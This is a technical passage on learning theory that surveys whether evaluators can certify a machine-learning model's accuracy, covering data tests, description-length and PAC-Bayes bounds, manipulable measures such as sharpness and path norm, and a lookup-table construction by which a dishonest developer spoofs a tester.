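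Turning a learner into a test is easier than the reverse. Suppose that whenever a function in the class produced the labels, the learner has at least a 3/4 chance of outputting a model with a true error of at most 10 per cent. Suppose also that the tester has twice as many pairs as the learner needs.

1. Split the pairs into two halves at random.
2. Run the learner on one half to get a model h.
3. Compute the fraction of pairs in the other half that h gets wrong.
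4. Answer "structure" if this is at most 20 per cent, and "noise" otherwise.

If a function in the class produced the labels, the held-out pairs are fresh labelled examples, because the learner did not use them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 of them are enough to keep the observed error within ten percentage points of the true error with 95 per cent probability. The test is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − (0.25 + 0.05), or 70 per cent. If the labels are coin flips, the held-out labels are independent of h, so h gets half of them wrong on average, whatever learner produced it. The observed error then exceeds 40 per cent with 95 per cent probability, and the test returns "noise".

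The argument depends on the tester running the learner. If a developer who had all the pairs hands over a finished model, none of the pairs is fresh, and the tester learns nothing from the same comparison with 1/2.

Turning a test into a learner is harder, because the test outputs only one word rather than a model. If the labels of m correctly labelled pairs are replaced with coin flips one at a time, the probability that the test outputs "structure" falls from at least 2/3 to at most 1/3, so the average replacement lowers it by at least 1/(3m). The test's output therefore depends, very slightly, on whether an individual label is correct. To predict the label of a new input, the learner guesses a label and puts the pair at a random position in the list. The pairs before it keep their correct labels, and those after it get coin flips. If the test outputs "structure", the learner keeps its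 guess. Otherwise, it predicts the opposite label.

Vadhan calculates that the prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(6m). For m = 1,000 that is 50.017 per cent, which is nearly useless by itself, but a technique called *boosting* can combine many predictors that are slightly better than chance into an accurate one. Vadhan's boosting method changes the distribution of the inputs as it runs, so his theorem needs a test that works for all inputs. Kothari and Livni use a method that changes only the labels. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) extends Vadhan's form of the equivalence to noisy labels.

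If the test needs m examples, the learner in Kothari and Livni's proof needs about m³/ε² to get within roughly ε of the best achievable error. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is a hundred billion examples. The equivalence is therefore looser in practice than their summary of the theorem suggests, which is that testing and learning need the same number of examples up to a constant factor.

The theorems show that any class with an efficient test for structure also has an efficient learner, so an evaluator can't efficiently test for rules from a class that is too hard to learn. With such a test and enough data, an evaluator could train their own model and would not need the developer's. The answer "structure" also describes only the data. It doesn't show whether a model has learned the true rule, because a lookup table fits the same data equally well.

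The easy direction also limits how spoofing can work. A strong spoofer is itself an efficient learner for its target, so a tester with enough extra examples can run it, several times if necessary, and find that the labels are not random. The deception must therefore lie in the model's code. A weak spoofer can use more time than the tester, so its labels may look random to the tester even though the spoofer can learn them.

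### A hardness proof that uses the argument

Researchers often use the easy direction in reverse. If certain data look random to every efficient test, no efficient algorithm can learn the functions that labelled them. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, applied this to *DNF formulas*, which are lists of conditions, called terms, joined by "or". An example with two terms is "drug A if the patient carries markers 3 and 8, or carries marker 5 but not marker 2".

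Their proof assumes that *local* pseudorandom generators exist. Each output bit of such a generator depends on only a fixed number k of the secret input bits. For each output bit, the generator picks k positions at random, makes them public, and applies a fixed public rule to the secret bits at those positions. The proof assumes that for any polynomial output length, there is a rule for which no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output from random bits with an advantage above 1/3.

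The generator's output can serve as a data set in which each input is a list of k positions and its label is the corresponding output bit. Daniely and Vardi show that a DNF formula with at most 2ᵏ terms computes all these labels. If an efficient learner for such formulas existed, the four-step test would return "structure" at least 70 per cent of the time on the generator's output and at most 5 per cent of the time on random bits. This advantage of at least 65 percentage points would contradict the assumption.

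It follows that no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with the input length, however slowly, even if the learner may output a program that is not a DNF formula. Similar proofs cover small neural networks, including some with three layers and normally distributed inputs. These results depend on an unproven assumption that is more specific than the existence of one-way functions. The theorems show only that some functions in each class are hard to learn. Those functions contain a secret random string, which the rule behind a real disease presumably does not.

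### Predictors that pass every test in a family

The tests so far look for a pattern in the data. An evaluator could also ask whether a model's predictions are compatible with what actually happens. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, study predictors that output a probability for each person, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Anyone can use such a predictor to simulate outcomes, by flipping a coin with the predicted probability for each patient. The predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a family of tests if every test A in the family obeys

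|Pr[A accepts a patient with the real outcome] − Pr[A accepts a patient with a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

A predictor can meet this condition without being close to the truth. If a pseudorandom function decides which patients survive, a predictor that gives everyone a probability of 1/2 passes every efficient test, even though each patient's outcome is already fixed. Reading the predictor's code does not help to reveal the outcomes, because the code contains only the number 1/2.

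Dwork and colleagues show how to construct a predictor that passes every test in any fixed family. The learner starts with an arbitrary predictor and repeatedly looks for a test that distinguishes its simulated outcomes from real ones with an advantage above ε. When it finds one, it uses that test to adjust the predictions. Each adjustment brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount, so after about 1/ε² rounds no test in the family succeeds and the process stops. If each test is a circuit of size s, the final predictor has a size of about s/ε², however complicated the true probabilities are.

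If a predictor passes and the family includes a test that identifies a certain group of patients, the predictor's average for that group differs from the group's actual survival rate by at most ε divided by the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, an ε of 0.001 keeps the average within ten percentage points of the actual rate. If the tests also take the predictions as input, they can enforce *calibration* within each group, which means that about 80 per cent of the members who receive a prediction of 80 per cent survive. The drug company's fraud would therefore fail if some test in the family identified the harmed subpopulation and ε were small enough.

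When a model answers only 0 or 1, a test that sees its predictions can accept whenever the outcome equals the prediction. This test accepts every simulated outcome but accepts a real outcome only when the model is right, so the difference between the two acceptance probabilities is exactly the model's true error. A model that guesses by coin flip therefore fails. The real outcomes must come from new patients, because a lookup table reproduces the outcomes of its own training examples exactly, and no test can distinguish those simulated outcomes from the recorded ones.

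Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access for a medical board that audits the predictor. In the table, n is the number of bits that describe a patient and q is the number of queries a test may make. The sizes are upper bounds, and O(·) hides constant factors.

| Access | What the board sees | Predictor size that is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patients with real or simulated outcomes | O(s/ε²) |
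| Sample | Also the prediction for each of these patients | O(s/ε²) |
| Query | Also predictions for any other patients it chooses | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | Also the program itself | n^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the last row, the size of each test may be any fixed power of n plus the program's length. For a fixed ε, all four sizes are polynomial, but the last two quickly become impractical. With ε = 0.1 and ten queries, the bound for query access is 10¹⁰⁰ times s, ignoring the constant in the exponent.

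Part of this increase is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct a population divided into groups, where the outcomes in each group are the answers to a harder computational problem than in the group before. A quick test cannot solve the harder problems by itself, but with query access it can get the predictor's answers to the easier problems and use them to check an answer to the next harder one. A predictor that passes all these tests must therefore solve the hardest problem. If counting groups of k mutually connected points in a network takes as long as researchers believe, no predictor much smaller than n^Ω(1/ε) can pass in general, where Ω(1/ε) means at least a constant times 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those courts use, should at least be able to query them.

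Under outcome indistinguishability, a random process can look like a fixed rule, which is the reverse of a pseudorandom function, where a fixed rule looks random. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) shows that such an imitation can also have a property that no efficient test can check. If the learner is given the exact number of inputs that the true function labels 1, it can produce random functions that each label exactly that many inputs 1 and still pass every test in a suitable family.

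### Training on a different distribution

In the trial with 150 patients, more patients from the same distribution would not have helped an efficient learner, but examples from a different distribution might have. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proved in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn certain classes of functions from examples drawn from the test distribution, although an efficient learner can learn them from examples drawn from another distribution.

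The construction starts with a pseudorandom function that has an n-bit key and yes/no labels. It changes the labels of n special inputs, the binary numbers from 0 to n − 1, to spell out the key. In the test, all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. With n = 100, a random input has about a one in 10²⁸ chance of being special, so a learner who trains on the test distribution will practically never see one, and all its labels will look like coin flips. A learner who trains only on the special inputs needs an average of about 519 random draws to see all 100 of them, after which it can read off the key and compute the label of every input.

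The result applies only to efficient learners, because with unlimited time a polynomial number of examples from the test distribution is enough. Pérez-Guijarro points out that the construction relies on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. The construction still shows that how useful a sample is to an efficient learner can depend on which inputs it contains, even when any large sample determines the function.

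A data test can mislead an evaluator in this situation, because a developer who has seen the special inputs can have a perfect model even though a training set drawn from the test distribution looks like pure noise. A few fresh labelled examples from that distribution would be enough to check the model, but no feasible number would let an efficient learner build one noticeably better than random guessing.

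## Testing from the training data and the model's weights

An evaluator who has the model as well as the training data can check how complicated the model is. A lookup table has to store its answers, so a program much shorter than the list of labels it reproduces cannot simply have memorised them. Learning theorists have built a test on this that needs no new data and works even if the developer is dishonest, but it rejects many good models. Researchers have proposed many other measurements of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these tend to correlate with good generalisation, but they do not guarantee it.

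### The description-length bound

Before anyone sees the data, the evaluator fixes a *code*, a rule that assigns strings of bits to models. One example is a programming language, in which each string is a program's text. The developer then sees the m training examples and hands over a model that has a b-bit description and gets every example right. The evaluator can then bound the model's true error in three steps.

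1. Take a single model with a true error above ε. It gets m random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm).
2. At most 2ᵇ models have b-bit descriptions. The probability that at least one of them has a true error above ε and still gets all m examples right is therefore at most 2ᵇ · exp(−εm).
3. Set this equal to a small number d and solve for ε:

ε = (b ln 2 + ln(1/d))/m.

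So with probability at least 1 − d, every b-bit model that fits the data perfectly has a true error of at most ε. This holds however the developer chose among these models, however much computing time that took, and even if the developer meant to deceive. To cover descriptions of all lengths at once, the evaluator uses a code in which no description is the beginning of another, and allows each b-bit model a failure probability of d · 2⁻ᵇ. These probabilities add up to at most d, and the formula stays the same. The formula is often called an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

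The table shows the bound for several models that fit their training data perfectly, with d = 0.01.

| Model | Bits | Examples | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten rules "drug A if the patient carries marker j" | 3.3 | 10 | 69% |
| The same | 3.3 | 100 | 6.9% |
| Pseudorandom function with a secret key | 100 | 1,500 | 4.9% |
| Program of 1,000 characters | 8,000 | 100,000 | 5.55% |
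| Table of arbitrary labels | 100,000 | 100,000 | 69.3% |

In the first row, the rule may well be correct, but ten patients are too few to certify it. In the third row, no efficient test of the data alone would find a pattern, but an evaluator who has the key can easily check that its 100 bits account for 1,500 labels. This assumes that the code already included the pseudorandom function, so only the key had to be written down.

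For the program of 1,000 characters, the evaluator gets a useful guarantee from the 100,000 old examples, without any fresh labelled ones. But 81 fresh examples would have given the same guarantee if the program had made no errors on them.

The table of arbitrary labels needs one bit per label, which pushes the bound above 1/2 and makes it useless. Compressing the labels almost never helps, because a bound below 1/2 requires a description shorter than about 72,000 bits, and at most one in 2²⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the possible lists of 100,000 labels has one.

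### Fixing the code before the data

The second step of the proof counts the models that the developer could have chosen, and the count is wrong if someone designs the code after seeing the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with the numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits these data, and so does

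x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps it to 9. The first belongs to the family a₁x + a₀, which has 19² = 361 members. The second belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members, so both need about 8.5 bits. Either count is valid if the evaluator fixed that family in advance. But someone who picked x³ − 4x² to suit the data has in effect searched all 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, and the honest price is 17 bits.

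A dishonest developer could even propose a language in which a single command retrieves the developer's lookup table. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the length of a description always depends on what its reader already has. The text of *Hamlet* takes up a whole file, but a reader whose computer can download it needs only a one-line command. An evaluator should therefore use a language and libraries that are older than the data, and run the program without a network connection.

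The examples must also be a random sample from D. If the drug company can choose which patients' data to publish, it can select patients that a short but bad rule happens to fit.

Counting a network's weights cannot replace counting its bits. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) show that for almost any distribution in the class they study, a network with roughly √N weights can fit N examples and fail to generalise. For a million examples, that is about a thousand weights. This does not contradict the bound, because a single weight can have many digits. To hold a million arbitrary labels, a thousand weights need a thousand bits each on average.

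### Why good models fail the test

Suppose the evaluator accepts a model if the bound is at most 10 per cent. The test is sound, because the probability of accepting a model whose true error is above 10 per cent is at most d. It is not complete, because it rejects every model with a long description, even one that makes no errors. With ten genetic markers there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, and any code can describe only a tiny fraction of them in 1,000 bits or fewer.

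Neural networks trained in the ordinary way can fail for a similar reason. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) presents networks whose boundary between the two answers is simple overall but has microscopic irregularities. These hardly affect the true error, yet the paper proves that *uniform convergence*, the technique of simultaneously bounding the error of every model a learner might output, cannot explain why such networks generalise.

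A good model may also have a short description that nobody can find. If the developer's program is long because it is clumsy or deliberately scrambled, the evaluator needs a shorter program with the same behaviour, and no algorithm can find the shortest one in every case. The search can take too much computation even when it is limited to certain kinds of program. Yu and colleagues identify a class of small networks that fit the data and generalise when there are enough examples, but prove that no efficient algorithm can construct them unless P = NP.

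The test is therefore consistent with the theorems of Moitra and colleagues, which rule out an efficient test that is both sound and complete. With d = 0.01, the test rejects at least 99 per cent of the coin-flip models in the spoofing game, and so rejects most of the perfect models too. An honest developer can help by supplying a short description, if it has one.

### Imperfect models and random models

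Most useful models make some mistakes on their training data. For these there is a weaker version of the bound, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, also use. With probability at least 1 − d,

true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/d))/(2m)).

For 8,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the true error can exceed the training error by at most 16.7 percentage points. This is three times the 5.55 per cent limit for a perfect fit.

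Describing a neural network exactly also wastes bits, because small changes to its weights usually make little difference. *PAC-Bayes* bounds avoid this by covering a random choice of model. The evaluator fixes a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, and the developer chooses another distribution Q afterwards. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − d,

average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/d))/(2m)).

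KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. If Q puts all its probability on one model, and P gives that model a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, the divergence is b ln 2, as in the description-length bound. It is much smaller if many models fit the data and Q is spread across them. Suppose a model drawn from P fits the data with probability one in a million, and Q is P restricted to the models that fit. The divergence is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. With 10,000 examples and d = 0.01, the average true error is at most 3.4 per cent.

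In *Position*, a paper on how easily measures of generalisation change, Zhang and Louis (2025) recommend a bound based on this idea. It estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. In their experiments on three sets of images, the bound correctly ranked the sets by difficulty and stayed close to the actual errors. But it depends only on the network's architecture and the training data, so it cannot expose a dishonest developer. A coin-flip network with the same architecture and a perfect training score would get the same value as a good one. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the bound applies to a randomly drawn classifier, which may not behave like the network people actually use.

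### Guarantees for language models

A network with a billion weights takes up 4 billion bits even if each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If it fitted 100,000 labelled patients perfectly, the formula would put its error rate below 27,700, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Language models are more promising because they train on far more data. A common recipe uses 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the description takes only 0.2 bits per training token.

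A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its loss on a token is −ln of the probability it gave to the one that came next. Qiu and colleagues use a bound that Finzi and others published in 2025. It applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model's predictions, and limits how far the average loss on new text can exceed the average loss on the training text. Up to a negligible term, the limit is

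C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of different tokens, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and C is the description length in bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens.

A model that guesses uniformly among the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary has a loss of 10.8. At 4 bits per weight, the limit is about 2.0 + 0.37Σ. Finzi and others used 4-bit rounding for the previous best bounds on models trained by this recipe. Qiu and colleagues shorten the description to about 1 bit per weight, which lowers the limit to about 0.64 + 0.19Σ. Without the Σ term, a limit of 0.64 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token is at most 1.9 times as high on the training text as on new text.

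The method describes how to train the network instead of listing its weights. A *student* network learns from text it generates itself, and a *teacher* network, which trains on real text, selects the samples.

1. The student and the teacher start with the same weights.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate samples, using a random-number generator with a public seed.
3. The teacher picks a candidate by a rule that makes its picks follow the teacher's own distribution. The description records only the candidate's number.
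4. The student trains on that candidate, the teacher trains on more real text, and they return to step 2.

Anyone who has the recorded numbers can repeat the student's training and get exactly the same network. Each number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits to record, so almost no bits are needed where the two networks agree. In experiments with networks of 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, this method took 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than recording the training data itself. Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. With the 20-token recipe, the bits per weight fell as the networks grew, so the guarantee became tighter.

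The guarantee covers the student, so an evaluator who relies on it has to use the student instead of the original model. Checking the guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Measuring the length of the description takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, and writing the description out takes time that grows exponentially with the divergence at each step. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate how long the description would be without producing it, so a sceptical evaluator has no short file to check and would have to repeat the training.

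A low average loss also doesn't rule out the drug company's fraud. Suppose one token in 10,000 names the right drug for a patient, and the model gives that name a probability of one in a million when it should be almost certain of it. This adds only 0.0014 to the average loss.

Guarantees are easier to get if the developer changes only a small part of an existing system. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of a prompt, the instructions given to a language model, instead of the error of the model's weights. If the model predates the data, only the bits needed to describe the prompt count towards the bound. A prompt of 50 tokens from the GPT-2 vocabulary takes about 781 bits. If the system gets all of 10,000 examples right, its true error is at most 5.5 per cent, with a failure probability of d = 0.01. With 1,000 examples the bound is 55 per cent, but a code that gives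 plausible prompts shorter descriptions could lower it to 14 per cent if it used 4 bits per token.

### Borrowing a guarantee from a simpler model

An evaluator who has new inputs without labels can sometimes certify a complicated model by comparing it with a simple one. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, develop such certificates. In the simplest version, the evaluator finds a surrogate model s with a good bound of its own and uses the fact that

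Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Pr[s(x) ≠ f(x)] + Pr[h(x) ≠ s(x)].

Estimating the last term requires no correct labels. Suppose the surrogate is the program of 1,000 characters, whose true error is bounded by 5.55 per cent, and it disagrees with the developer's model on 2 per cent of 18,445 new inputs. The true rate of disagreement is then very likely below 3 per cent, so the true error of the developer's model is at most about 8.6 per cent. The probability that at least one of these two bounds fails is at most 6 per cent.

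Comparing the developer's model with an accurate surrogate works even if the model is enormous and unreadable. A model that guesses by coin flip would disagree with the surrogate about half the time. The method fails in the spoofing game because the tester lacks either new inputs or the time to learn an accurate surrogate.

An evaluator can also compute an error bound for a compressed version of the developer's network. *Bound to Disagree* describes a 2022 method by Lotfi and others that trains a network in a small number of dimensions and then rounds its weights. Zhang and Louis found that the compressed networks made many mistakes on their training data, and that this training error accounted for most of the bound. They conclude that the bound does not explain why the original network generalises. The bound is still valid for the compressed network, but anyone who uses that network has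 to accept its higher error.

### Norms, margins and sharpness

Many proposed measures of generalisation use simpler properties of a trained network. A *norm* measures the overall size of its weights. The *margin* is how far its score for a training example is from the point where the answer would change. *Sharpness* is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Each has some theory behind it. For instance, if the loss rises slowly, the weights need fewer digits, which suggests a shorter description.

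Some of these quantities appear in proven bounds, but those bounds are usually too weak to use. Jiang and others concluded from a large comparison that "almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current deep learning tasks" (quoted in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A bound is vacuous if it guarantees an error rate no better than random guessing. Researchers therefore often drop the guarantee and test only whether a measure ranks networks correctly. For example, in a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference, entrants submitted programs that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, and the organisers scored how well these numbers predicted generalisation. According to Zhang and Louis, neither Jiang and others nor Dziugaite and others, in their large comparisons, found a single measure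 that accounts for generalisation under all the changes to training that they tried.

Zhang and Louis tested how much the measures depend on incidental details of training. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on pictures of clothing and calculated its *path norm*, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. With the Adam optimiser, the path norm was around 0.1 at one learning rate. When they reduced the learning rate tenfold, it rose to between 100,000 and a million on small training sets, then fell roughly 10,000-fold as they added data. The test error barely changed. The path norm also continued to change after the network had reached a perfect training score, rising with Adam and slowly falling with another optimiser.

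Another measure, based on PAC-Bayes, was less sensitive to such details. But it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs, although the networks' errors on these differed clearly. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when a different optimiser produces a different function, but they object to large changes when test error and predictions stay practically the same.

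### Changing a measure without changing the model

Dinh and others showed in 2017 that anyone can change a network's sharpness without changing any of its outputs. Take a network with two weights, u and v, that computes

h(x) = v · max(0, ux).

Multiplying u by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, so the squared loss is (uv − 1)². The weights u = v = 1 fit it perfectly, and so do u = 100 and v = 0.01. At a perfect fit, the largest curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for the first pair and about 20,000 for the second. Adding 0.01 to v raises the output from 1 to 1.01 in the first network and from 1 to 2 in the second. But before this change, the two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same true error.

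An evaluator can choose a measure that this change does not affect, such as the path norm, which depends on the product uv. The path norm is still easy to manipulate, because multiplying the last layer of a yes/no classifier by 0.001 makes it much smaller without changing any answers. Dividing the norm by the margin removes this effect, but Zhang and Louis found that the ratio also changed greatly with the optimiser and the learning rate.

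A dishonest developer can also make a bad network look flat. Suppose the network answers 1 when its score z is positive, and its loss on an example with label 1 is the usual ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a training example with a score of 1, multiplying the last layer by 50 raises the score to 50 and reduces the curvature with respect to the earlier weights by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. No answer changes. A coin-flip network that is right on every training example can therefore have almost no curvature on any of them.

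The comparisons and the competition used networks trained in the ordinary way, so even a measure that ranked all of them correctly might fail on an adversarially designed network. Moitra and colleagues show that, under their cryptographic assumptions, no efficiently computable function of the weights always controls the true error.

### Limits that more computing cannot remove

Some failures have nothing to do with computing time. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, study an evaluator who must estimate a model's true error from the model and its training data. The estimate may be any function of the two, however long it takes to compute. Their result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of possible models, written v here. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the number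 of examples m is at most v/2, no estimator is reliably accurate to within about

(v − m)/(4v),

which is at least 1/8.

The trial with ten patients and 1,024 possible combinations of markers illustrates the proof. If the class contains all functions, v is 1,024. Suppose coin flips decided the correct drug for each combination. One developer guessed the target correctly in advance, and another picks at random one of the 2¹⁰¹⁴ functions that fit the ten patients. The evaluator sees ten examples and a function that fits them, and any such pair is equally likely to come from either developer. The first developer's model has a true error of 0, and the second's has a true error of about 49.5 per cent. Any estimate is therefore off by at least about 25 percentage points for one of them.

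The description-length bound avoids this problem because it gives only an upper limit, which is far too high for most functions. Gastpar and colleagues argue that their theorem applies to many published bounds based on norms and sharpness when applied to large networks, but acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree. They recommend that anyone who proposes such a bound state the distributions or training algorithms for which it is tight.

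Knowing the training algorithm does not always help. Suppose drug A is better for patients who carry an odd number of markers from an unknown subset of the ten. A learner that prefers subsets without marker 10 trains on nine random patients. In about 29 per cent of cases, exactly one subset of the first nine markers fits these patients, whatever their labels are, and the learner chooses it. The model is then perfect if marker 10 is irrelevant, but wrong on exactly half of all inputs if it matters, because any two different rules of this kind disagree on half of them. The evaluator knows how the learner works but has no information about whether marker 10 matters. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for every learner with this kind of preference, the evaluator's estimate of the model's accuracy is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 0.14. With 11 possible labels instead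 of two, the figures are 45 points and 0.4.

As in the spoofing game, these models are either perfect or no better than a coin flip, but they are hard to test for a different reason. Here the training data lack the necessary information, so a faster computer would not help, but a tenth suitable patient would supply it. In the spoofing game, an evaluator with unlimited time could work out the target and check the model against it. More training data would not help an efficient evaluator there, because Moitra and colleagues' cryptographic construction works for any polynomial number of examples.

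The 2025 paper by Gastpar and colleagues also proves that a tight bound exists for an algorithm that is stable enough on the distributions in question. An algorithm is *stable* if removing several training examples hardly changes its loss. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) develops bounds based on stability and implements them for gradient-based training, the usual way to train neural networks. Such a bound covers only models that the stable algorithm produced. An evaluator can't tell from a finished model which algorithm produced it, and so would have to repeat the training if they distrust the developer.

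## A lookup table that a slower learner can hide from a faster tester

A dishonest developer can use a plain lookup table to defeat a tester, even if the tester can read every entry. Moitra and colleagues use such a table to prove their theorem without cryptographic assumptions. In the bad case nearly half of the entries are wrong, but a tester with less computing time than the learner cannot tell the bad table from the good one.

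For any positive constants a and c, the theorem guarantees an efficient public procedure that generates targets and an efficient learner that c-weakly spoofs these targets from nᵃ examples. Both the procedure and the learner depend on c, so each learner defeats testers up to a certain speed, and no single learner in the proof defeats every polynomial-time tester.

Two simpler games, which do not appear in the paper, help explain the construction. In both, the developer knows the whole target in advance, which breaks a rule of the spoofing game.

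### A table of coin flips

Suppose three genetic markers divide patients into eight kinds, and a separate coin flip decides which of two drugs is better for each kind. The target is then a table of eight random bits, and the developer knows all of them. The evaluator receives two labelled examples, which happen to fall on the entries 010 and 110. The developer then flips another coin. If it lands heads, the developer hands over the true table. If it lands tails, the developer hands over a table that keeps those two entries and fills the other six with new coin flips.

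No test can distinguish these cases, because any table the evaluator might receive, such as 00111010, is equally likely in both. On heads, the eight original coin flips produce it with probability 1/2⁸, or 1/256. On tails, the two original flips that the developer kept match it with probability 1/4 and the six new flips match it with probability 1/64, so the combined probability is again 1/256. Even an evaluator with unlimited time is therefore right only half the time.

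Computing time doesn't help because no rule connects the entries. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses the same fact to show a limit on repairing a model that may be corrupted. Whoever repairs the model can query it, but if the true function has no structure, labelled examples of any kind don't help predict the labels of new inputs. Repairing the model is then no more efficient than learning the function again from random samples.

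An honest learner would fail for the same reason. After seeing two entries, it can only guess the other six. If the table had 524,288 entries, a learner would need about 7.2 million random examples, on average, to see them all. With far fewer, it could never produce the true table, which the spoofing game requires it to do half the time.

### A table from a short seed

Now suppose the developer fills the table with the output of a pseudorandom generator and keeps the seed. As with a pseudorandom function, a short rule exists, and an evaluator with unlimited time could find it by trying all the seeds. An efficient evaluator can't tell the true table from the altered one, for two reasons:

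- It accepts the true table about as often as a table of coin flips. Otherwise anyone could distinguish the generator's output from random bits, by reading a few labelled examples off the string and running the evaluator's test.
- It accepts the altered table about as often as a table of coin flips. Otherwise anyone could distinguish the generator's output from random bits by altering the string in the same way before running the test, because a table of coin flips is still a table of coin flips after the alteration.

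If no efficient algorithm has an advantage above ε against the generator, the two acceptance probabilities differ by at most 2ε, so the evaluator guesses the result of the coin flip correctly with probability at most ½ + ε.

This developer still has an unfair advantage, because it got the seed from somewhere other than the examples. In the spoofing game, the learner must find the rule itself.

### A learner that has only the examples

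A full-strength pseudorandom function would be too hard for both the learner and the tester, so Moitra and colleagues need a function that is feasible within the learner's time budget but not within the tester's.

Let r be 2 plus the larger of a and c. The function g takes a key k and the number i of a table entry, and returns one bit, g(k, i). It has three properties:

- The key has only 3r · log₂ n bits, so there are n³ʳ possible keys, which is a polynomial number.
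- A polynomial-time algorithm can compute g.
- If the key is random and n is large enough, no algorithm that runs in O(nʳ) time can predict every entry, or even any one entry, with probability above ½ + 1/nʳ. This holds even if the algorithm gets the key and all the earlier entries of the table.

An ordinary pseudorandom function can't have the last property, because anyone who has the key can quickly compute all its values. Here, computing the next entry takes too long even with the key. The proof obtains g differently depending on whether *permanents* are easy to compute. (The permanent of a square matrix is like its determinant, but adds every product instead of subtracting some.) The version below assumes they are easy.

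The game then runs as follows.

1. The public procedure picks a random key k and keeps it secret. The table has N entries, where N is the largest power of 2 that is at most nᵃ⁺¹. The first log₂ N bits of an input give the number i of an entry, and the correct label is g(k, i). The remaining bits make no difference.
2. The learner and the tester receive nᵃ random inputs with their correct labels.
3. The learner secretly flips a coin.
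4. On heads, it goes through all the keys and finds those that give the correct label for every example. It picks one of these keys at random and writes out the whole table for it.
5. On tails, it copies the labels of the entries that occur in the examples, and flips a coin for every other entry.
6. In both cases it outputs a program that looks up an input's entry in the table and returns it.

A toy version has two-bit keys and eight entries.

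| Entry | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Key 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Key 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A possible model on tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the secret key is 10 and the examples fall on entries 010 and 110, both with the label 1. On heads, the learner finds that only key 10 fits and outputs that key's row. On tails, it keeps the two labels and fills the other six entries by coin flips. In the last row, three of those six are right by chance, so the model is right on five of the eight entries. A real table is much longer than the list of examples, so the copied entries hardly affect its accuracy.

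On heads, the learner may pick a wrong key that happens to fit all the examples, but for large n that key's table will almost certainly be wrong on at most a fraction 1/ln n of the entries. A key whose table is wrong on more than that fraction fits all the examples with probability at most (1 − 1/ln n) raised to the power nᵃ, which is tiny for large n even after multiplying by the number of keys. The fraction 1/ln n shrinks to zero as n grows, as the definition of weak spoofing requires. This is the argument behind the description-length bound, applied to the learner's short list of candidates.

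Unlike the code of the lookup table for ten patients, the code here doesn't reveal whether the model is good. The good model and the bad one are both tables of N random-looking bits, and their programs are otherwise identical.

### Changing one entry at a time

To show that a fast tester can't distinguish these tables, the proof first compares a table from g with a table of coin flips. It uses a *hybrid argument*, which turns one table into the other in small steps.

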